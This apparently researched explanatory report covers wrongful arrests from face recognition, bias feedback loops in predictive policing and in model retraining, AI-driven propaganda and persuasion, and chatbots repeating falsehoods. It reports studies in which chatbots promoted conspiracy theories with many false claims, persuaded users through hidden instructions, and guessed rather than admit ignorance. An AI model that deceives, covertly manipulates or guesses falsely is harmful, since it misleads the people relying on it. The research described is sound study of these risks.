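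Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, spent more than five months in custody after her arrest in July 2025. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, suspected her of bank theft, although she says she had never been to the state. According to her lawsuit, an investigator from a neighbouring force ran the photo on a suspect's fake ID through face recognition, which suggested Lipps's social media picture as a possible match. Her build, facial features and tattoos differed from those of the woman on the security footage. Prosecutors dropped the charges after she provided bank records showing she had been in Tennessee.

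Lipps is suing for $10 million, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). Part of her detention was due to alleged probation violations in an unrelated case, so the face match may not account for all of it.

Police overlooked equally obvious signs that they had the wrong person in other cases. Yu and Wessler note that Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking, and that Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the man New York police wanted. Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

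Sometimes someone outside the police force runs the search. Police in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's system matched his face (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*). In Kimberlee Williams's case, somebody on an email list of police and private investigators ran the search, and the detectives never learned who had run it or how.

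Better software would have prevented some of these arrests, but not the underlying mistake. Even a very accurate algorithm returns innocent people when the offender is missing from the gallery. Human reviewers were supposed to catch such errors, but they failed because they saw the computer's answer before forming their own, much as in the hiring experiments.

### What judges have decided

On 6 November 2026, Kentucky federal judge Chad Meredith ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The case concerns Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity,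 which protects officials from many lawsuits.

Meredith was deciding whether to dismiss the lawsuit, so the ruling does not establish that the detective, who denies wrongdoing, broke the law. The principle also protects people only when police have nothing besides the match. In most of the known cases, police had a line-up or an officer's visual comparison as well.

A federal judge in Michigan called Woodruff's arrest troubling but dismissed her lawsuit in August 2025 (Michigan Public, 2025). The carjacking victim had picked Woodruff from a photo line-up, and the judge found that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the reasonable grounds that American police need for an arrest. If courts accept such line-ups as corroboration, the Kentucky principle will do little to protect people in her position.

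### The police case for face recognition

Modern face recognition is very good at finding people. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. They ranked it first even when the search photo was 17 years newer, badly shadowed or taken from a steep angle. He concludes that a search will succeed if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the gallery, and the photos are reasonably good and not too old. But very low-resolution pictures, which are often all the police have, can produce high scores for the wrong person.

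London's Metropolitan Police uses live face recognition, in which street cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. The force reported 962 arrests with it in the year to September 2025. The cameras scanned more than 3 million faces and gave ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people. Ten alerts are too few to estimate the racial gap reliably. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of the technology's benefit, because police might have caught some of those arrested without it.

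Live systems have two safeguards that Dillon lacked: the list is short compared with a gallery of millions, and an officer can talk to the person and check their identity on the spot. The London results are therefore weak evidence about searches that start from a blurry picture and end in an arrest warrant months later.

Florida's gallery includes driving licence photos, and the picture that led police to Lipps came from social media, although American defenders of the technology argued that most of the photos police search are mugshots (Fortune, 2023). Searching mostly mugshots would limit how many people are exposed to false matches.

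The strongest argument for the technology is that police made mistakes long before they had it. Wrong identifications by eyewitnesses have contributed to many wrongful convictions, and 16 known wrongful arrests in about seven years is a small number for a widely used tool. The evidence lacks a comparison of similar investigations with and without face recognition that counts both the offenders caught and the innocent people arrested.

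### How fast is use growing?

British police scanned about 4.7 million faces with live cameras in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023, according to the *Guardian* and Liberty Investigates. In January 2026 the government announced plans to increase the number of camera vans from ten to 50.

Figures for American police are much poorer. Dillon's original complaint, ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), states that Florida's system handles more than 8,000 searches a month and that at least 196 agencies had access to it in 2022. But Georgetown University researchers reported 8,000 searches a month in 2016, so either use has barely changed in a decade or the complaint repeats an old number.

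The use of face recognition has expanded more clearly in immigration enforcement. In 2025 US immigration agents began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people by photographing their faces. Illinois and Chicago said in a lawsuit filed in January 2026 that agents had already used it more than 100,000 times. Even one false match per 1,000 uses would mean about 100 wrong identifications, each made in the street while an agent decides whether to detain someone.

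## Can biased AI make people and later systems more biased?

Biased AI can make both people and later AI systems more biased, at least in experiments. This happens through a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape the data or people that later systems learn from. Such a loop could raise the rate of harm even if AI use did not grow. Researchers have produced these loops in policing simulations, in real models retrained on AI-generated data, and in laboratory studies of people who saw an AI's answers. None of these experiments followed a system in everyday use, and some of the loops stopped growing or reversed.

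### Patrols that create their own evidence

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to direct patrols. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but one has 11 recorded incidents and the other has 10. Every day the police send their only patrol to the district with the higher count, where it records one incident. After 100 days the counts are 111 and 10, so the first district seems to have about 11 times as much crime. If its residents are mostly Black, and its one extra incident came from heavier policing in the past, the software has widened a small racial gap in recorded crime without using anyone's race.

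Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed a less crude rule. Each day an officer visits one of the districts at random, with chances in proportion to the recorded incidents, and adds a record after finding a crime. The long-run result depends on whether crime really differs:

- If crime is equal, the share of patrols settles at a random value. Starting from 11 and 10 incidents, the first district gets 52% of patrols on average, and about two times in three its share ends up between 42% and 63%. The software never learns that the districts are the same.
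- If officers find crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the second district's share of patrols tends towards 100%.

When districts have equal crime rates, the feedback loop on average preserves each one's starting share of patrols. Patrols can eventually concentrate in one district if the rates differ, but this can take a very long time. Two districts that start with equal shares of patrols and have crime rates of 10% and 11% would need billions of times as many records as they started with before 90% of patrols went to one of them. The split drifts much faster in software that discards old records, because the total stops growing and each new record carries as much weight as earlier ones did.

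The researchers also simulated patrols with data from Oakland, California. Estimates of drug use implied that the district with the most recorded incidents should get 56.7% of patrols and the district with the second most should get the rest. When the simulation used only crimes that officers discovered themselves, it ended up sending every patrol to the first district.

Using crimes that residents report partly fixes the problem, because these reports don't depend on where the police go. If reported crimes get half the weight, the paper's formula gives the first district about 60% of patrols, only three percentage points too many. A system that relies on burglary victims' reports should therefore misallocate patrols much less than one that relies on drug arrests, if people in both districts are equally willing to call the police.

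Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't require access to the software's code. When a patrol finds a crime, the police keep the record with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but 90% of patrols go to A. Out of 100 crimes that officers find, 90 are in A and 10 are in B. Keeping 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B leaves nine from each. In simulations, this moved patrols towards the right split. The simulations included PredPol, a commercial product that Los Angeles police used, although its predictions stayed noisy.

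The correction adjusts for how often police visit a district, but not for any racial bias in whom they arrest there. The evidence for both the loop and the correction comes from a mathematical model and simulated patrols. A test in a real city would need a measure of crime that doesn't depend on patrols, such as a survey of victims, because researchers can't tell a feedback loop from a real difference in crime using arrest counts alone.

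### Models trained on AI-made data

Developers train models on AI-made data partly on purpose, because good human data are scarce, and partly by accident, because the web now contains so much AI text. They also use models to label data. Törnberg found that such labels carry stereotypes, so a moderation system trained on them could learn to penalise African American English.

A bias can grow in this process because models tend to favour the most likely answer. If 60% of the managers in a dataset are white, a model that always picks the most likely option will make every manager white in the next dataset, while a model that reproduces the original proportion will keep it at 60%. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) reports that how much a bias grows depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data.

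Rare groups can also disappear by chance. If a group makes up 1% of the faces a model generates, and the next model trains on 100 of them, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 belongs to that group. Later models that train only on this output can't bring the group back.

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) tested racial groups directly, using FairFace, a collection of photographs covering seven of them. Each model learned to classify artificial faces as male or female from the previous model's labels. Within ten generations, accuracy fell from 57% to chance, and the accuracy gap between groups grew by about ten percentage points. This is weak evidence about good systems, because the first model was barely better than chance. More troublingly, each model looked almost perfectly accurate and fair when the researchers scored it against its predecessor's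 labels, so a developer whose test data came from the same loop would not notice the problem.

More recent experiments have mostly measured gender bias. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small Qwen model on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 occupations, then put it through five rounds of training on AI-written ones. The AI either completed the openings of real biographies or wrote new ones from examples. In each round the researchers either continued training the latest model or went back to an earlier version and trained that on the new text. They measured how differently the model recognised men's and women's occupations (a higher score means more bias) and tested its general knowledge:

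| Training method | Gender gap at start | Highest gap | Gap after five rounds | Knowledge score after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model, completed biographies | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32% |
| Latest model, new biographies | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 | 25% |
| Earlier version, completed biographies | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39% |
| Earlier version, new biographies | 13.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37% |

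In all four cases, the gap widened in the first round while the knowledge score barely moved from its starting value of 42%. Bias can therefore increase before a model shows obvious damage. By the time the gap returned to 13.5 in the second row, the model was doing no better on the knowledge test than random guessing, so the return isn't a recovery. The gap also jumped by as much as four points between rounds, so the differences between the four methods may be partly noise.

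He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, found a similar drift in medicine. When each generation of models was trained only on the previous one's output, the share of men in AI-generated medical images rose from 53% to 70% by the fourth generation. Rare findings such as fractures disappeared from written reports. Generating more data did not prevent this, but mixing in real data and filtering for quality preserved much of the variety.

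### How much real data is enough?

Real data slow the loop, but they contain bias too. A simple model shows how the two effects combine:

next gap = *s* × *g* × current gap + (1 − *s*) × gap in real data

Here *s* is the share of training data that AI made, and *g* is how much a model enlarges a gap in the data it learns from. Suppose the gap in real data is 10 points and *g* is 1.5:

| Round | All AI-made | Half AI-made | One-tenth AI-made |
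|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 12.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 14.4 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 33.8 | 15.8 | 10.6 |

With only AI-made data, the gap grows by more each round. When half the data is AI-made, the gap grows by less each round and levels off at 20. Growth accelerates only if *s* × *g* is above 1. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion with more general mathematics: repeated training can avoid drift if every round includes real data, but models can still reproduce distortions in those data.

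In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained Llama 3.1 8B on equal parts real and AI-written text. Over several rounds, the salaries it suggested rose for men and fell for women, and it recommended fewer Arabic candidates for jobs. The AI-written text came from neutral prompts.

GPT-4o mini moved in the opposite direction. After training on a larger dataset that was half AI-written, it recommended more women and suggested higher salaries for them. Li and colleagues think the model's earlier training in fairness may explain this. If so, a loop can strengthen whatever preference a model starts with, including the slight preference for Black names that Gao and colleagues found in most newer models. But Li and colleagues did not test race and ran only one round with GPT-4o mini.

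Most experiments of this kind are harsher than ordinary training because they discard the human data after the first round, whereas developers can keep it. Filtering out AI text is harder than keeping human data, because AI text is difficult to recognise. Rebalancing the groups works only if the data contain enough good examples of each. In Wyllie and colleagues' experiment, rebalancing failed on the FairFace dataset because the image generator produced too few usable non-white faces.

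Bias can also drift without any retraining, when one model's output becomes another's input. Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, had one model describe a picture and another draw a new picture from the description, over and over. The people in the pictures tended to become younger, and in pictures of emotions they more often looked female. A few additional runs leaned towards lighter skin but were too small to establish a racial trend.

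### People who learn an AI's bias

People can follow biased advice without becoming more biased themselves. The participants in Wilson and Caliskan's hiring experiment saw the AI's recommendation while choosing. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether the bias also appears in judgements people make before seeing the AI's answer. Its experiments had 1,401 participants in total.

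In one experiment, 50 people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition system on these answers, and it labeled the groups "more sad" 65% of the time.

A new group of 50 people then did the task with the system. They gave an answer, saw the system's answer and could then change their own. Their first answers were "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they used the system, 56.3% over the whole session with it (*d* = 0.84) and 61.4% in the last part of the session. There was no significant change when other people took the AI's place.

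The AI enlarged the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers gave it accurate answers with a bias of three points, it learned a bias of three points. When they gave it random answers with the same bias, it output "more sad" every time, because that was the most likely answer. Picking the most likely answer also makes bias grow in models trained on AI-made data.

People also trusted the AI more, changing their answer in 33% of disagreements with it, compared with 11% of disagreements with another person. When the researchers told participants that the AI was a human, the participants still learned its bias, but less of it.

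A second experiment, with 120 people, suggests that the bias people learn from an AI can be much smaller than the AI's own. Participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right, alongside an algorithm that overestimated by 25 points. Their own bias rose by only two points, from 0.6 to 2.7 (*d* = 0.28), although it reached five points in a follow-up in which another 50 people used only that algorithm. Participants underestimated how much the biased algorithm had affected them. An accurate algorithm reduced their errors by about a tenth.

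The experiment closest to racial bias used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for a photo of a financial manager, it produced a white man 85% of the time. Glickman and Sharot had 100 people repeatedly choose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. The faces were of a man and a woman from each of three racial groups (white, Asian and Black). Some participants then saw the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, while a control group saw abstract patterns. Afterwards, both groups chose again.

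| Person chosen | Before AI pictures | After AI pictures |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4% | 38.2% |
| White woman | 14.9% | 14.4% |
| Asian woman | 20.2% | 17.1% |
| Black man | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| Black woman | 11.1% | 10.1% |

The share for Asian men barely changed. In the control group, the share for white men fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the groups was moderate (*d* = 0.46), and the result held in a follow-up with a slightly different task.

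The pictures clearly changed participants' answers, but less clearly their attitudes. Participants may have treated the pictures as information about who works in finance, or guessed what the experiment was about. Choosing a face is also different from rejecting a real applicant. The pictures favoured white men in particular, so the experiment can't fully separate racial bias from gender bias. Asian women lost a larger share of the choices than Black men and women combined.

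Glickman and Sharot note that it is unknown how long the learned bias lasts. These experiments also covered only one turn of the loop, from people to an AI and back to other people. To test for acceleration, researchers would have to train a second AI on answers from the people the first one influenced, then measure how much bias a third group learned from it.

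## Does AI make false information cheaper and more persuasive?

AI makes false information cheaper to produce. A chatbot that argues with people can also change their minds more than a written message or a skilled human persuader can. Tailoring the argument to each person adds little. But most of this evidence comes from experiments that paid people to take part. When researchers had a chatbot slip political arguments into everyday conversations for eight weeks, participants' opinions hardly changed.

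In the harm formula, lower cost increases the number of false messages, and greater persuasiveness increases the harm each message does once somebody reads it.

### What changed when a propaganda site adopted AI

The website DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Its operators spread invented stories, including one, repeated by members of the US Congress, that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. They surrounded these stories with news taken from elsewhere to make the site look genuine.

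Until September 2023 they copied this news almost word for word, mostly from the partisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. Then they began to have OpenAI's GPT-3 rewrite articles, many of them from Fox News. The date of the switch is clear because an article published on 20 September included a note that GPT-3 had generated it. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared the site's output before and after that date, using 22,889 articles:

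- **Quantity:** The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the switch. Output had dropped in the two months just before it, and including those months would have made the increase look larger.
- **Range of topics:** Average entropy, a measure of how widely an article's content is spread over 28 topics, rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This is only a rough guide to the site's range, because it measures how mixed each article is rather than how much the articles differ from one another.
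- **Credibility:** The researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from both periods. Articles from before and after the switch raised agreement with their main claims by similar amounts, and readers found the site equally credible.

AI therefore seems to have increased output without lowering quality, although something else at the site may have changed at the same time. Most of the additional articles were slanted versions of real news, so 2.4 times as many articles doesn't mean 2.4 times as many falsehoods. Copying was already cheap, but AI let the operators give articles from mainstream sources the slant they wanted. One leaked note described an article as favouring Republicans and Trump.

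Earlier operations needed many more people. Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of about 400 during the 2016 US election and published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. DC Weekly alone averaged about 650 articles a week over the eight months that Wack and colleagues studied. The comparison is rough because the agency also ran fake personas and nobody has published DC Weekly's staff numbers or costs.

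The cost of persuasion includes getting people to read a message as well as writing it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that, including the cost of reaching voters, changing one voter's mind costs $48 to $74 with AI and $100 with traditional campaigning. By that estimate, AI would save about a quarter to a half of the total, even if the writing cost almost nothing.

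### Are AI-written falsehoods more believable?

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific consortium based in Switzerland, combined the results of earlier experiments in a meta-analysis. It covers 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*. People in more recent studies considered AI-generated text more accurate and credible than people in older studies did. But people became more sceptical over time of images and video, including deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people).

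Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), who both work with the panel, conclude in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* that text is now the more immediate danger. They also write that people often find false AI text more believable than true information.

The trend is hard to interpret because the older and newer studies used different materials. Text may have become more convincing, or researchers may have picked more plausible claims. Scepticism about video doesn't protect everyone. Valenzuela and Herasimenka report that a former French ambassador to Israel shared an AI-generated video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv in March 2026.

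A large European experiment gives less reason to think that AI text is more persuasive than the truth. In *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, Stefkovics and Gere (2026) asked 27,000 people in 27 countries to rate eight headlines about the war in Ukraine. Humans wrote four of the headlines and AI wrote the other four, and two in each set were false.

| Headlines | Rated mostly or completely real | Willing to share |
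|---|---|---|
| Real | 57% | 34% |
| Fake | 34% | 26% |
| Made by AI | 47% | 31% |
| Made by humans | 44% | 29% |

Whether a headline was true affected its score far more than whether AI or a person had made it. Fake headlines made by AI scored only about 0.05 points higher on a four-point scale than those made by people, and with just two headlines of each kind, the wording of one could explain the difference. People also doubted much of the real news, so a misinformation campaign could do harm by making them distrust true reports as well as by making them believe false ones.

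For short texts, AI looks about as convincing as a human propagandist. This was already roughly true of GPT-3. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) found that it could write highly persuasive propaganda articles. AI has a clearer advantage in conversation, where it can reply to the person it is trying to persuade.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

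*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

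A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message the model had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The researchers also measured what made a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.5 |
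| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Extra tuning for persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

A model's size therefore affects how persuasive it is, but later training can have a larger effect. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be equally large, yet the difference in their persuasiveness is bigger than the gain the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Tuning also made a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. Safeguards on the largest commercial models would not stop somebody from using a small open one.

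The measured effect of personalisation on persuasion is surprisingly small. Campaigns used to have to profile people and write separate messages for them, and *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* explains why language models might remove that burden. But cheap tailoring helps a campaign only if tailored messages work better, and Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that they were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

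Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interactive messages either, which conflicts with the British study's result for conversations. The British sample was far larger, so its result deserves more weight. Neither study shows what a chatbot could do after months of private conversations with someone. The models in the British study had only a person's starting opinion, the reasons for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party.

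### Persuasive models were less accurate

The chatbots were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.3 percentage points. But models that made more claims also got more of them wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The newer version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one.

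Across all conditions, conversations averaged 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. In the conditions the researchers identified as most persuasive, conversations averaged 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. That is an increase from about one inaccurate claim per conversation to between six and seven.

The inaccurate claims don't seem to have made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but did not persuade people any better. The falsehoods look more like a by-product of making many claims quickly, so a campaign could spread misinformation unintentionally by choosing the most persuasive chatbot.

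### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

Earlier research did not show that AI was better at persuasion than people. *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, a review of eight studies, found no significant overall difference. More recent experiments have used stronger models and more skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 against human persuaders, many of whom could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with a chat about something non-political:

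| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. The advantage might be much smaller in speech, where nobody can deliver 300 words at once.

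The AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. Participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for talking to a professional canvasser.

Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). But five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

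It is less clear whether chatbots are becoming more persuasive. The AI in the 2026 experiments moved opinions by about 14 points, compared with 11.8 for the newer GPT-4o in 2025, but the issues and instructions differed. Models released around the same time also differ in persuasiveness. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026) found that Claude models were the most persuasive of those tested and Grok the least.

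### Can chatbots spread conspiracy theories as well as correct them?

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, reports some of the most hopeful results on AI and misinformation. About 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to each person's own evidence over three rounds. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

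The same ability can also work in the other direction. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans and asked each to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued either for the theory or against it. Starting with unsure people makes the comparison fair, because both kinds of argument had room to change their minds. The numbers show the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100:

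| Model | Told to promote the theory | Told to debunk it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-4o's standard safeguards made almost no difference. The three newer models in the table were more effective than GPT-4o in both directions, although the researchers tested them on a separate group of people. When promoting a theory, Claude made false claims 41% of the time, Grok 82% and Gemini 89%.

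By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief in it fell by 14 points. A capable model can therefore resist this kind of misuse, but most of the leading models did not.

Debunking had some advantages over promotion that don't show up in the average effects. In the experiment with GPT-4o's safeguards removed, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved 7% that far. In the test of the newer models, participants also wrote mock social media posts. Debunking cut the share who would post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points. Promotion by Claude and Grok increased that share by less than nine points, which was not statistically significant, and promotion by Gemini had no clear effect.

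Corrections also worked well. After the researchers told participants that GPT-4o had misled them and had the model rebut its false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start. But everyone who had been misled got this correction immediately, as research ethics requires, so the experiments can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted without it. People misled by a chatbot outside a study may never see a correction.

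Asking GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its power to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds. This probably differs from the British finding that made-up claims did not help because the subjects were different. Both sides of a debate about taxes have plenty of true facts to use, but few true facts support the idea that aircraft trails contain mind-altering chemicals. In about 15% of conversations, the model told to be accurate didn't argue for the theory at all. In the rest, it could still mislead people by choosing true facts that looked suspicious and leaving out the context, which a fact-checker would struggle to flag.

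### Why ordinary users are harder to persuade

A paid participant in these experiments has to have the conversation. A citizen can close the window, or never raise the subject. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and survey experiments measure only the second. The average effect on a population depends on both:

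average effect = share of people reached × effect on those reached

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested secret and open persuasion by a chatbot in a field experiment. They built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used a normal chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

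Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (about 0.05 points on a five-point scale), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 (about 0.5 points). In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, hidden persuasion would shift the result by 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would shift it by 21 points.

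The gap is partly due to how rarely the chatbot mentioned basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. The secret instructions raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on those people, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A brief remark during a chat about household budgets seems to persuade people much less than a full debate. The effect may also have faded, because some people had heard the argument weeks before the final survey.

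A company could give its chatbot stronger instructions, but users would be more likely to notice. Even these restrained instructions made people rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and made them less willing to keep using it. Suspicion may also reduce the chatbot's influence, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is politically biased.

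The field experiment is strong evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change millions of opinions through a chatbot's instructions. It is weaker evidence about false information, because arguments about basic income need not be false. It also doesn't cover people who choose to ask a chatbot about a conspiracy theory, or fake accounts that join online debates. The experiment may even have made persuasion easier than usual, since the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which few people have firm views.

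Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to change. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* describes experiments during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which chatbots changed views of candidates by several points less than they changed views on issues. People also seldom ask chatbots about elections. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. Politics, public policy and social issues together came up in nearly 6%, so chatbots have more chances to influence people's views than the election figure suggests.

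## How often do chatbots and AI search summaries repeat false claims?

When researchers ask popular chatbots about claims known to be false, about a quarter to a third of the answers repeat the claim or fail to correct it. On multiple-choice questions about the day's news, the best chatbots are right more than nine times out of ten. In tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, the share of test questions on which chatbots repeated a false claim almost doubled between August 2024 and August 2025, but later results don't show it still rising.

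### Why a chatbot repeats a falsehood

A chatbot may repeat a false claim because it guesses, because it accepts a false premise in the question, or because it finds a bad source on a topic with few good ones.

Many tests of AI models reward guessing. If a right answer earns a point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that sometimes says "I don't know". Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, subtracts points for wrong answers in its AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge. It also reports wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines to answer. The figures below come from the firm's reports *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

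| Model | Share of missed questions on which it guessed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The number of wrong answers depends on both knowledge and caution:

share of answers that are wrong = (1 − share answered correctly) × share of the rest guessed

A model that answers more questions correctly can also give more false answers. For example, a model that answers 65% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the rest would give false answers to 21% of all questions. One that answers 55% correctly and guesses wrong on 11% of the rest would give false answers to only 5%. The best models have still improved on the test's overall score, which is zero when right and wrong answers are equally common. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models scored above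 zero in the first results, and the leader scored 13. GPT-6 Astra later scored 44.

Even models that can look things up do worse when a question contains a false premise. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked six models 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories over two weeks in February 2026. For four days, they also added a false detail to questions about American and Canadian news. Four leading models scored between 88% and 96% on the normal questions, but between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones.

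Spotting a false premise did not guarantee a correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged fewer (59%) but did best overall, because its searches often found the true facts anyway.

Bad searches also caused most of the errors on normal questions. Of the 1,497 wrong answers, 39% came from failing to find a relevant article and 33% from relying on an article about something similar. When a model found the right article, it almost always gave the right answer.

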